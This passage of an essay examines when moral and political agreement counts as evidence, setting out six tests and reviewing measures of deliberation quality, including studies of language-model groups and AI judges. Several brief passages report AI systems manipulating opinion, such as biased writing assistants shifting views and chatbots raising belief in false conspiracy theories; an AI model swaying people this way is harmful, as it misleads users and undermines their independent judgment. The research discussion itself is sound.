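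Philosophers disagree about how much dependence among believers matters. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a person who relies on someone else can still add support if they assess the source and watch for reasons to doubt it. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, replies that an extra opinion adds nothing if an observer could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already counted. The two accounts agree about many cases. Suppose a student copies a friend's answer to a yes-or-no question but would catch half of the friend's mistakes. If the friend is right five times out of six, the friend's answer alone justifies 83% confidence. The student's agreement raises this to 91%, while agreement from a student who worked alone and was as accurate as the friend would raise it to 96%.

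Barnett argues that people's opinions can be dependent even if they have never met. He imagines millions of people judging a chicken's sex by the way it struts, a method that is 90% reliable and that nobody can misapply. Their unanimous verdict is still only 90% reliable. Similarly, if a million people correctly apply the same moral principle to caged hens, their agreement provides only as much evidence as one person's judgment.

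### Hearing from the people affected

Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, starts from the nearly worldwide consensus against slavery that formed in the nineteenth century. Most people today think humanity learned something, but they need a way to show this without assuming their own view is right. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging the change by how it came about. If people changed their norms by correcting a bias or trying out a new way of living, that is a reason to think the new norms are better.

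Condorcet, whose theorem shows the value of independent voters, is one of Anderson's examples of bias. He opposed slavery but wanted to end it gradually. Tam recounts in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that Condorcet imagined people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Anderson argues that Condorcet had the right principle but was too privileged, and too isolated from enslaved people, to apply it well. Adding more Parisian philosophers in the same position would not have corrected this bias.

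Black abolitionists corrected some of these errors by demanding equal rights where many white allies offered pity and protection. After emancipation, freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of their labor. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that their participation led to freer working arrangements than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have produced.

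Anderson's method still partly assumes the answer, because it draws its lessons from a change that almost everyone already regards as progress. It also relies heavily on the history of slavery.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher generalises the idea. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* describes his "democratic contractualism", in which people settle moral problems through a conversation that includes the perspective of everyone affected and allows feeling as well as argument. Kitcher intends it for real people and thinks moral progress would have been faster if they had used it.

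### Why some philosophers distrust consensus

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that every consensus is a temporary result of power and leaves somebody out, so Habermas's conditions cannot be met even in principle. She still wants citizens to share a commitment to liberty and equality, but expects them to keep fighting over what those words mean, as adversaries rather than enemies. Her warning is useful, but to compare two majorities, a reader still has to ask whom each one excludes and whether those people had something relevant to say.

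In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Iris Marion Young distinguished between people who are absent from a discussion and people who are present but ignored, often because of how they speak. A tenant who describes a damp flat by telling a story about a sick child may get less attention than a landlord who quotes average repair costs. Young therefore defended storytelling and rhetoric as ways of informing a discussion.

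In 2001 Young added that everyone in a discussion may share an assumption that favours the powerful. Her example was the debate over poverty in the United States, where opposing sides agreed that poor people mainly lacked the skills to get jobs. Bringing more people into such a debate helps only if some of them question the assumption.

Other sceptics think some moral conflicts have no single right answer. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality really conflict, and that people can reasonably choose between them in different ways. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues apply a similar idea to what they call radical moral disagreements, such as those over abortion, in which coherent moral outlooks support opposite positions and there is often no principled middle ground. They are wary of AI tools that aim to bring people closer together. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of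 views about immigration may have reconsidered, grown tired or deferred to the chatbot.

If people disagree because they weigh the same values differently, a sudden majority needs an explanation. Suppose a country has long been split over euthanasia, with some people giving more weight to personal choice and others to protecting vulnerable patients. If support reaches 90% after a campaign, the country may have found a policy that meets both concerns, or people may have stopped thinking about one of them.

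### The six tests

The tests below combine the conditions that these accounts share with the objections of their critics.

| Test | Agreement passes if |
|---|---|
| Either-way | The same process, used on the same people, would not have produced similar agreement on the opposite view |
| Independence | People reached the view by several separate routes that were unlikely to lead to the same mistake |
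| Inclusion | Those who bear the cost of the view, or of rejecting it, put their case to the people judging, who took it seriously |
| Openness | People would keep the view after learning how they came to hold it |
| Challenge | People keep the view after hearing the best opposing case |
| Freedom to dissent | People could have refused to agree without losing much |

The either-way test comes closest to the likelihood ratio, but researchers can rarely rerun a process for the opposite view. The other tests are often easier to apply and give clues about how such a rerun would have turned out. The openness test resembles one that Bernard Williams proposed in 2002 for beliefs that suit the powerful, which is whether people would give up the belief if they understood how they came to hold it.

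### Where the tests go wrong

The **either-way test** is whether bad arguments would have persuaded people equally well. Predictable agreement can still be earned, since good arguments also persuade predictably. A geometry teacher can predict that almost every student will accept Pythagoras's theorem, but students who check each step would not accept its opposite as readily.

Whether agreement was earned can depend on how broadly one describes the process that produced it. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it has no agreed solution. British abolitionists held meetings, circulated poems and petitions, and printed a diagram of the slave ship *Brooks* with hundreds of people packed side by side. According to Tam, they also appealed to national honour, which had earlier helped to sustain support for the slave trade. Poems and appeals to honour could therefore work for either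 side. An accurate diagram that shipowners were free to dispute was much better evidence. In practice, it helps to ask which parts of a campaign changed people's minds and to test each one separately.

**Independence.** A sound view can spread from a single source. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Columbia University historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that lasting and successful moral advocacy against slavery arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and then spread around the world. Counting each country that later abolished slavery as a separate discovery would therefore overstate the evidence. But enslaved people had attacked slavery in many earlier societies, and their resistance gives the view that slavery is wrong much broader support than the spread of the British campaign does.

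Tam objects that Anderson's example, British abolitionism, fails the inclusion test because most British abolitionists were white and people enslaved in the colonies could not take part equally or directly. Some formerly enslaved people did take part, including Olaudah Equiano, whose 1789 autobiography became a bestseller. Even so, a movement can evidently reach a sound conclusion while largely speaking for others, and campaigners for animals, infants and future generations have to do so.

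Young pointed out that people can speak at length and still have no influence. A list of witnesses is therefore weak evidence of inclusion unless the decision-makers responded to the testimony in their final decision or their reasons for it.

**Openness.** The philosopher G. A. Cohen realised that he accepted a distinction about language largely because he had studied at Oxford, and would probably have rejected it at Harvard. This troubled him, but he kept the belief. A belief can have an accidental origin and still have good reasons behind it.

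People may also keep a view because they are stubborn. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, telling participants about the bias afterwards did not reduce its effect, so the agreement would have passed a simple version of this test. People may also drop a view they should keep. Someone who learned from a frightening film that kidnapping is wrong should not change their mind when they remember the film.

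One test is to **challenge the view** and see whether people still hold it. But a skilled opponent can talk people out of a sound view. Chatbots raised people's belief in mostly false conspiracy theories, so if people drop a view after one conversation, that is poor evidence against it. The test works better when people have time to check claims and someone competent can reply to the challenger.

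Repeated challenges can also be unfair to the people whose standing is in question. A religious minority should not have to win a public debate every year to keep its right to worship. A society can let critics reopen the question without requiring the minority to answer each one.

**Freedom to dissent.** Agreement passes this test if people could have disagreed without being punished for it. Agreement that slavery is wrong fails today, because someone who defended slavery at work could lose friends and perhaps a job. The number of people who agree today therefore adds little to the evidence, though this doesn't make the view doubtful. Agreement can be stronger evidence when people risked something by giving it. In 1787 a group of men tried to push the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson off a pier in Liverpool, so people there were unlikely to join him just to fit in.

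### When people hide what they think

Kuran's account of preference falsification explains why the freedom to dissent matters. People weigh what they privately want against the rewards and punishments for saying it, which can depend on how many others speak up. If everyone waits for others to go first, a view can appear to have overwhelming support when it does not.

In a 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran imagined ten people who differ in how much open opposition they need to see before joining it. One will oppose the government regardless. The thresholds of the other nine are 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. Open opposition stays at 10% because one person speaking out isn't enough to meet anyone else's threshold.

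Suppose a bad experience lowers one person's threshold from 20% to 10%. That person joins the opposition, raising it to 20%, which is enough for the next person to join. Each new opponent brings in another until opposition reaches 90%. A poll of publicly stated opinions would show 90% support for the government before the change and 10% after it, although only one person had become more willing to oppose it.

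Secret ballots can reveal opposition that people are afraid to voice, but they may come too late. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argued that when people stop voicing objections, others stop hearing them and may come to accept the public view sincerely. He used India's caste system as one example. A secret ballot held after several generations could find real agreement that fear had helped to create.

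### The eight cases compared

The table applies the tests to the agreement that someone might cite in each case. "Yes" means the agreement passes the test. The entries are judgments based on the available evidence, and "unknown" usually means nobody has asked the relevant question.

| Agreement | Either-way | Independence | Inclusion | Openness | Challenge | Freedom to dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
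| Universal Declaration: 48 votes to none | Partly | Partly | No | Probably | Yes | Partly |
| Vape consultation: 81% against restrictions if all responses count | No | No | No | Nobody to ask | No | Nobody to ask |
| Slaughterhouse poll: 47% for a ban | No | Partly | No | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Irish assembly: 64% for unrestricted abortion | Probably | Partly | Disputed | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Polis in Bowling Green: 2,370 ideas with at least 80% support | Partly | Mostly | Unknown | Unknown | No | Yes |
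| Community Notes: a published note | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Mostly | Partly |
| Habermas Machine: an endorsed statement | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Yes |
| Moral chatbots: a shift towards one theory | No | No | No | Unknown | No | Yes |

The tests show different things, so adding up the passes would be a mistake. The moral chatbots failed the either-way test, and that alone makes a shift towards one theory poor evidence. The Universal Declaration's failure on inclusion mainly limits whose agreement the vote can represent.

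The digital cases pass the test of freedom to dissent more easily than any other. The test is good at detecting the kind of pressure Soviet biologists faced, but anyone can disagree with a chatbot or tick "no" in an anonymous survey. It is the only test that the slaughterhouse poll and the moral chatbots clearly pass. Organisers who offer anonymity as proof that agreement is genuine have ruled out only one way of engineering it.

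The Irish assembly is hard to judge on inclusion because people disagree about who is harmed. The assembly heard from affected women, but an opponent of abortion would say that the unborn are harmed most and can never speak. Many supporters would deny that an early fetus has interests to represent. Applying the inclusion test strictly would mean taking a side on abortion first. The challenge test is more useful here, since members questioned advocates from both sides before voting.

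For the Habermas Machine, it is hard to decide what would count as an opposite result. A group that favours a higher minimum wage should get a different statement from a group that opposes one, so different outcomes for different groups are not a fault. It would be worrying if the same five people endorsed a well-drafted statement in favour and then an equally well-drafted one against. Endorsement rates alone cannot show whether they would do so.

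Community Notes scores only "partly" on freedom to dissent because, although its raters use aliases, newcomers who dissent too often cannot write notes. This penalty is far milder than the Gulag, but it applies to the judgments the system counts.

The fake majority in the vape consultation fails every test that applies to it. The 79.6% in favour of restrictions among the accepted responses would do better, because real people were able to say no. But the form did not require them to consider the best case against their view.

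### Agreement that began badly

An agreement's history is evidence of its worth, but later events can change that worth. Suppose 80 of the 100 people who watched the film about caged hens still oppose cages a year later. They then spend a weekend questioning farmers, vets and campaigners, and 70 of the 80 vote against cages in a secret ballot. They have now faced the objections the film left out.

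The film may still influence how they interpret what they hear. To find out, the organisers could run the same weekend for 100 similar people who have never seen the film. If about 70 of this group also vote against cages, the film no longer explains the result. If only 45 do, the film probably still accounts for about 25 of the 70 votes.

Rawls thought a whole society could go through a similar change. People might first accept toleration as a truce, then come to value the institutions it makes possible, and finally hold it as a principle they would keep even if they gained power. But as Kuran's example of caste shows, a society that punishes objectors can also raise children who sincerely approve of its rules, so later sincerity is not enough to show that agreement was earned. The later agreement is better evidence if critics could speak in the meantime and people had real experience of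 an alternative.

Individuals can change in this way too. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts how John Newton, a deeply religious man, took part in the slave trade without scruples and looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists began to challenge it. He left the sea in 1754 and published his pamphlet against the trade in 1788. Newton may have needed a movement to make him reconsider, but he knew the trade firsthand because he had commanded slave ships.

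The Universal Declaration gained some support of this kind when newly independent states endorsed it in the 1960s. Their endorsement is further evidence for the principles, but it only partly makes up for the original exclusion, and the 1948 vote still did not represent all humanity.

People can misread later experience just as they can misread a poll. After emancipation, many white observers took lower food production and shorter working hours as proof that freed people were unfit for freedom. Tam reports Anderson's explanation that freed people were growing a wider range of crops to feed themselves, recovering from their injuries and spending time with their families. Anyone relying on the white observers' account would have concluded that experience had vindicated slavery's defenders.

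## Measuring the quality of agreement

Applying the six tests takes judgment, and organisers usually want a number. Researchers have built several scores that measure something other than the share of people who agree. But even that share depends on rules that readers rarely see.

### Three counts of the same 100 groups

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) analysed 100 small groups that had tried to solve a logic puzzle by text chat. Participants saw cards such as A, K, 4 and 7 and had to decide which ones they needed to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. Everyone chose cards before the chat and could change their choice later. A group reached full consensus if its members ended with the same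 cards, whether or not they were right.

| Rule | Whose answers count | Groups in full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Last recorded choice | Everyone's, even if they never wrote a message | 24% of 100 |
| Submitted answers | Those of people who submitted one | 52% of 98 |
| Active members | Those of people who wrote at least one message | 57% of 100 |

About a fifth of the participants never wrote anything. Suppose three members of a group settle on A and 7, while a fourth, who began with A and 4, stays silent. The group has no consensus under the first rule and full consensus under the third. Under the second, the result depends on whether the silent member submitted an answer. Each rule is defensible, but the first counts an old choice as a current opinion, and the third leaves out people who may disagree. Of the 45 groups in which everyone wrote something, 51% reached consensus.

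Consensus was also a poor guide to the right answer. Under the first rule, 11% of the groups agreed on the correct cards and 13% agreed on wrong ones.

### Groups of language models

Some researchers use groups of language models to predict how people would deliberate. Shao gave each model one real participant's starting answer and had the models discuss the puzzle. In the 45 groups where every person had written something, the models reached full consensus 85% of the time in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode, compared with 51% for the people. These gaps of 34 and 44 points widen to 62 and 72 across all 100 groups under the first rule, partly because the models almost never stayed silent.

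The extra agreement did not make the models reliable. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning models still agreed in 99% of groups, and in 74% of all groups they agreed on a wrong answer. On the original puzzle, they agreed 91% of the time even when they had no access to one another's messages. Much of that agreement came from running one model several times, so it should count as little more than a single answer.

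The error may be in the opposite direction on moral questions. In a test based on 20 students in Japan who discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, the models changed their starting opinions less than the students did. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to correct simulated moral debates by simply subtracting 34 points.

### Scoring how people talk

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003), by Marco Steenbergen and colleagues, turns Habermas's ideas about good discussion into a scoring scheme, the Discourse Quality Index, and applies it to a House of Commons debate. Coders read a transcript and score each relevant passage on several scales. On the justification scale, a speaker who says only "ban cages" scores 0 because they give no reason. A speaker who gives a reason without connecting it to the ban scores 1, one complete argument scores 2,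 and two or more score 3. Other scales cover appeals to the common good, willingness to compromise, and respect for groups, demands and counterarguments.

Coders can apply the scheme consistently, but its creators, Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, acknowledge in *Conclusion and research outlook* (2009) that consistent scores do not prove that the index measures deliberation. Bächtiger and Lindell note that researchers have not set a threshold for high or low quality. Scores can therefore show that one debate was better than another, but not that either was good.

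Speakers who know the criteria can raise their scores by thanking their opponents and adding reasons, without reconsidering anything. Language models write this way by default. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,320 discussions among groups of five language models. The discussions averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the index, almost the same as the 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But the models rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated on a view they already shared.

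Payment can affect the score too. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) included engagement among its seven scales and paid a bonus to the quarter of participants who sent the most messages. The bonus applied in every condition, so comparisons within the study are fair, but it could make these groups look more engaged than groups without a bonus.

### Agreeing about what is in dispute

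In 2006 John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed looking for agreement about the dispute itself, which they called metaconsensus. Opponents may accept each other's values as legitimate and each other's factual beliefs as credible, and agree on which options are open to them. In Northern Ireland, for example, someone with a British identity might accept that an Irish identity deserves respect without sharing it.

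A survey organiser can ask each camp whether the other's main concern should count in the decision. If 90% of egg farmers say that hens' suffering should count, but only 40% of campaigners say that food prices should, the organiser should report both figures. Averaging them to 65% would hide how much less often campaigners recognise the farmers' concern. People can also say that a concern should count simply because saying so requires nothing of them.

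A more formal measure applies when people rank options. Suppose the options are to keep cages, require larger cages, or ban cages. Anyone who sees these as steps from less protection to more should not rank the middle one last. The score is the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single order of this kind, so if 85 out of 100 fit, it is 0.85. In 2013 Christian List and colleagues found that deliberative polls tended to raise this share, especially on issues that had received little public attention.

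The score needs a baseline. Four of the six possible rankings fit the order, so random answers would score about 0.67. An organiser can also guarantee a perfect score by dropping the middle option, since every ranking of two policies fits.

### Whether reasons and preferences match

The Deliberative Reason Index measures whether people who share considerations, meaning relevant values and beliefs, also share preferences. In *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023), participants in 19 forums rated statements about an issue, typically 20 to 40 of them, and ranked a short list of policies, both before and after deliberating.

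For each pair of people, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two people's answers line up perfectly, and −1 means they are opposite. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes how researchers plot each pair as a point, with a higher score when the points lie closer to the line where the two correlations are equal. Flechtner gives the formula:

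index = 1 − 2 × average gap between the two correlations

The table applies it to two invented groups discussing caged hens. The first is divided, and everyone in the second ranks the policies in the same order.

| Pair | Divided group: considerations | Divided group: policies | Gap | United group: considerations | United group: policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner and vet | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
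| Campaigner and farmer | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Vet and farmer | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The divided group has an average gap of about 0.17 and a score of 0.67, while the united group has an average gap of 0.8 and a score of −0.6. A poll would show unanimous support in the united group, but its members' stated reasons explain little of that support.

The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. The largest rise was in a 12-member citizens' jury on a road through an Australian rainforest, from −0.07 to 0.49. Preparing groups to work together made the biggest difference, especially when members wrote their own rules for discussion. In a Swedish study, people who answered the survey twice without deliberating showed no comparable improvement, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the gains. All the forums were in Western countries, and the analysis covers only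 387 of the 722 people who deliberated.

Language models did much worse on this index than on the Discourse Quality Index. Flechtner's groups of models gained about 0.03 when given detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.10 in human citizens' assemblies. The models did best on a practical question about a bridge, and their scores fell on some ethical disputes, including one about begging. Flechtner suggests using the index on the Habermas Machine to learn whether its users take in one another's reasons or merely accept the wording.

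A higher score on the index does not always mean better agreement. A Catholic and a utilitarian who both oppose torture would lower the score because they reach the same policy from different considerations, yet that difference can make their agreement stronger evidence for the policy. Two camps that had memorised their parties' reasons along with their policies could score close to 1.

The score can also rise when dissenters leave. In one forum on climate change, some of the firmest sceptics left once they realised their views would not prevail, and the score improved afterwards. A report should therefore state how many people left and give the score for those who completed both surveys.

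Random answers can also look reasoned. In *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, Veri (2026) simulated random answers and got average scores of 0.39 for groups of 30 people and 0.68 for groups of 100. Veri's version of the index correlates statements with policies across people, then compares two halves of the group. Chance correlations shrink as the group grows, so the halves look more alike. Giving less credit to correlations near zero reduced the scores to 0.13 and −0.09. Niemeyer and colleagues compare pairs of people instead and describe a random pattern as scoring close to 0. Anyone publishing scores from the index should say which version they used and what random answers would have scored.

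### Asking which value is wiser

A moral graph records which values people consider wiser in a given situation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built one with 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. An AI interviewer then asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone offered a slogan, the interviewer asked what they paid attention to when they made such choices in their own life. It then turned the answer into a short description of a value.

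Participants next read stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second for that situation. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method devised for web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value. Suppose people think finding out why a child avoids homework is wiser than punishing the child, and making a plan together is wiser still. Making a plan then gets some credit from the judgment that finding out why is wiser than punishment, even if nobody compared making a plan with punishment directly.

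When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. On the abortion question, women who had had or considered an abortion expressed "informed autonomy" more often than any other value. That value rose in the PageRank results as more people took part but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This may mean the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand, although the evidence is one value on one question.

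The stories are the weak point because each made a case for only one direction of change. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The graph contained only one small loop, in which the arrows led back to where they started. But if GPT-4 usually told the story of two values in the same direction, the graph would look orderly whatever people thought. Showing half the participants each story in reverse would test this. If majorities called the change wise in both directions, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' judgment.

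The graph is intended for training AI systems. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were training a model on a larger graph but did not yet know whether people would prefer to use that model.

### Scoring a text apart from its support

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) scored the quality of policy statements separately from how many people would support them. They scored specificity from 0 to 3, justification from 0 to 2, and acknowledgment of other perspectives as 0 or 1. Validity was 1 for a serious proposal and 0 for anything irrelevant or designed to trick the system.

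quality = validity × (specificity/3 + justification/2 + acknowledgment) / 3

"Wages should be fair" would probably score 0. "The minimum wage should be £15" would score about 0.22 if it received 2 for specificity and 0 for everything else. Unlike the DELTA measure of ambiguity, this score does not test whether people apply the words in the same way.

In one study, 44 American students wrote policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. They tried to win the support of 90 people who had given recorded interviews, and a language model predicted how much each interviewee would support each draft. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while others saw only the predicted support.

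Both groups of students reached about 70–75% predicted support, so that measure did not distinguish them. Average quality was 0.46 among students who heard the reasons and 0.35 among those who saw only the numbers, although a gap that size could plausibly be due to chance. The clearest difference was in acknowledging other perspectives, where the groups scored 0.59 and 0.31 respectively. One student in the numbers-only group described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning" to attract more support.

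The quality score is also easy to game. Adding "some people disagree because of the cost" could raise the score by a third of the scale without changing the policy. A cruel policy can also be specific and well argued, so the score cannot replace a moral judgment.

### When AI judges agree with one another

Ravi and colleagues used a language model to score the statements, as many researchers now do to save time. When AI judges disagree, an obvious remedy is to clarify their marking instructions. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five AI judges that marked summaries of news articles. They identified the instructions that caused the most disagreement and had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrite them without seeing any human marks.

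Rewriting the disputed instructions raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting other instructions had little effect, so the choice of instructions mattered. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably improve. On two other datasets, medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to count as an effect under the study's rules.

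Han and Kim suggest that rewriting an ambiguous instruction may give it a meaning the human experts did not intend. A facilitator who "clarifies" a vague motion could likewise change what a group meant. The study doesn't show that this happens, because no people worked from the rewritten instructions. People can also object that the new version is not what they meant. If agreement rises after someone clarifies a text, the organiser should ask the original participants whether it still expresses their view.

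### Four cheap checks

Most organisers will never calculate a Deliberative Reason Index, but they can add a few questions to a survey.

Organisers can ask participants again several weeks later, since persuasion can fade, as it did in the experiment with champion debaters. They should count how many individuals kept their answer, because the total can stay the same while people switch in both directions. A control group shows how much opinions change anyway.

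An organiser can test whether support holds up against the strongest counterargument by showing it to a random group within the sample before asking the question. If support is 70% among people who did not see the counterargument and 45% among those who did, many of those who said yes without seeing it had probably not considered it. Opponents should write the counterargument, because an organiser who wants a high figure can choose a weak one. Another random group should read the best case in favour, so that the test can also show whether opposition weakens.

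Some people endorse a policy without knowing why anyone rejects it. Researchers can measure how common this is by asking supporters to **explain the opposing view** and asking opponents whether the explanation is fair. The exercise may also help people listen. Ravi and colleagues cite research on Reflect, a system that prompted users to restate one another's points and made them more satisfied with the communication. A fair summary shows that someone knows the objection, though not that they can answer it. Because chatbots can write good summaries, people should give theirs in person or by phone.

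A **costly choice** tests how much people care. The survey organiser can offer each respondent £5 to keep or to give to a campaign for or against the policy. If the organiser carries out only one choice in 50, picked at random, the payments for a survey of 1,000 people come to £100. But £5 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the organiser needs to compare results within income groups. People also make sacrifices for bad causes, so their willingness to pay is evidence that they hold a view strongly, but not that the view is right.

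### A sample report

Suppose a council wants to know whether residents would support serving only cage-free eggs in schools. It invites 10,000 residents at random and gets 1,200 replies. Half of the respondents see a short question, and the other half see one that adds the expected cost of £6 a year per pupil. All the figures are invented.

| What the council reports | Result | What to bear in mind |
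|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 58% yes, 27% no and 15% don't know when the question mentions the cost | The margin of error is about four points and covers only chance variation |
| Participation | 12% of those invited replied; people over 65 are 19% of residents but 31% of respondents | Nobody knows what the other 88% think |
| Wording variants | 74% yes when the question does not mention the cost | The 16-point gap suggests that many people had not thought about the cost |
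| Stability | Six weeks later, 450 of the 600 who saw the cost answered again; support among them had fallen from 58% to 54%, and fell to 48% after they read a farmer's case against the change | Of the 261 who first said yes, 220 said so again before reading the farmer's case; 150 people did not reply |
| Recorded dissent | Of the 162 who said no when told the cost, 71 objected to the cost, 38 doubted that hens would be better off and 29 feared for farm jobs; 24 gave other reasons or none | Of 90 parents who pay for school meals, 44% said yes, with a margin of about ten points |

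A press release could say that 74% of residents want cage-free eggs in schools. With the rows side by side, a councillor can see that support is lower when people know the cost and may not be a majority once they have heard from a farmer. The councillor can also see the most common objection, which the council could address by paying the extra £6 itself.

The council should publish the empty table, with the exact questions and counting rules, before it sends invitations. Otherwise it could try several definitions of support and report only the most flattering one. The same 100 puzzle groups, for example, could be described as reaching consensus 24% or 57% of the time, depending on the definition used.
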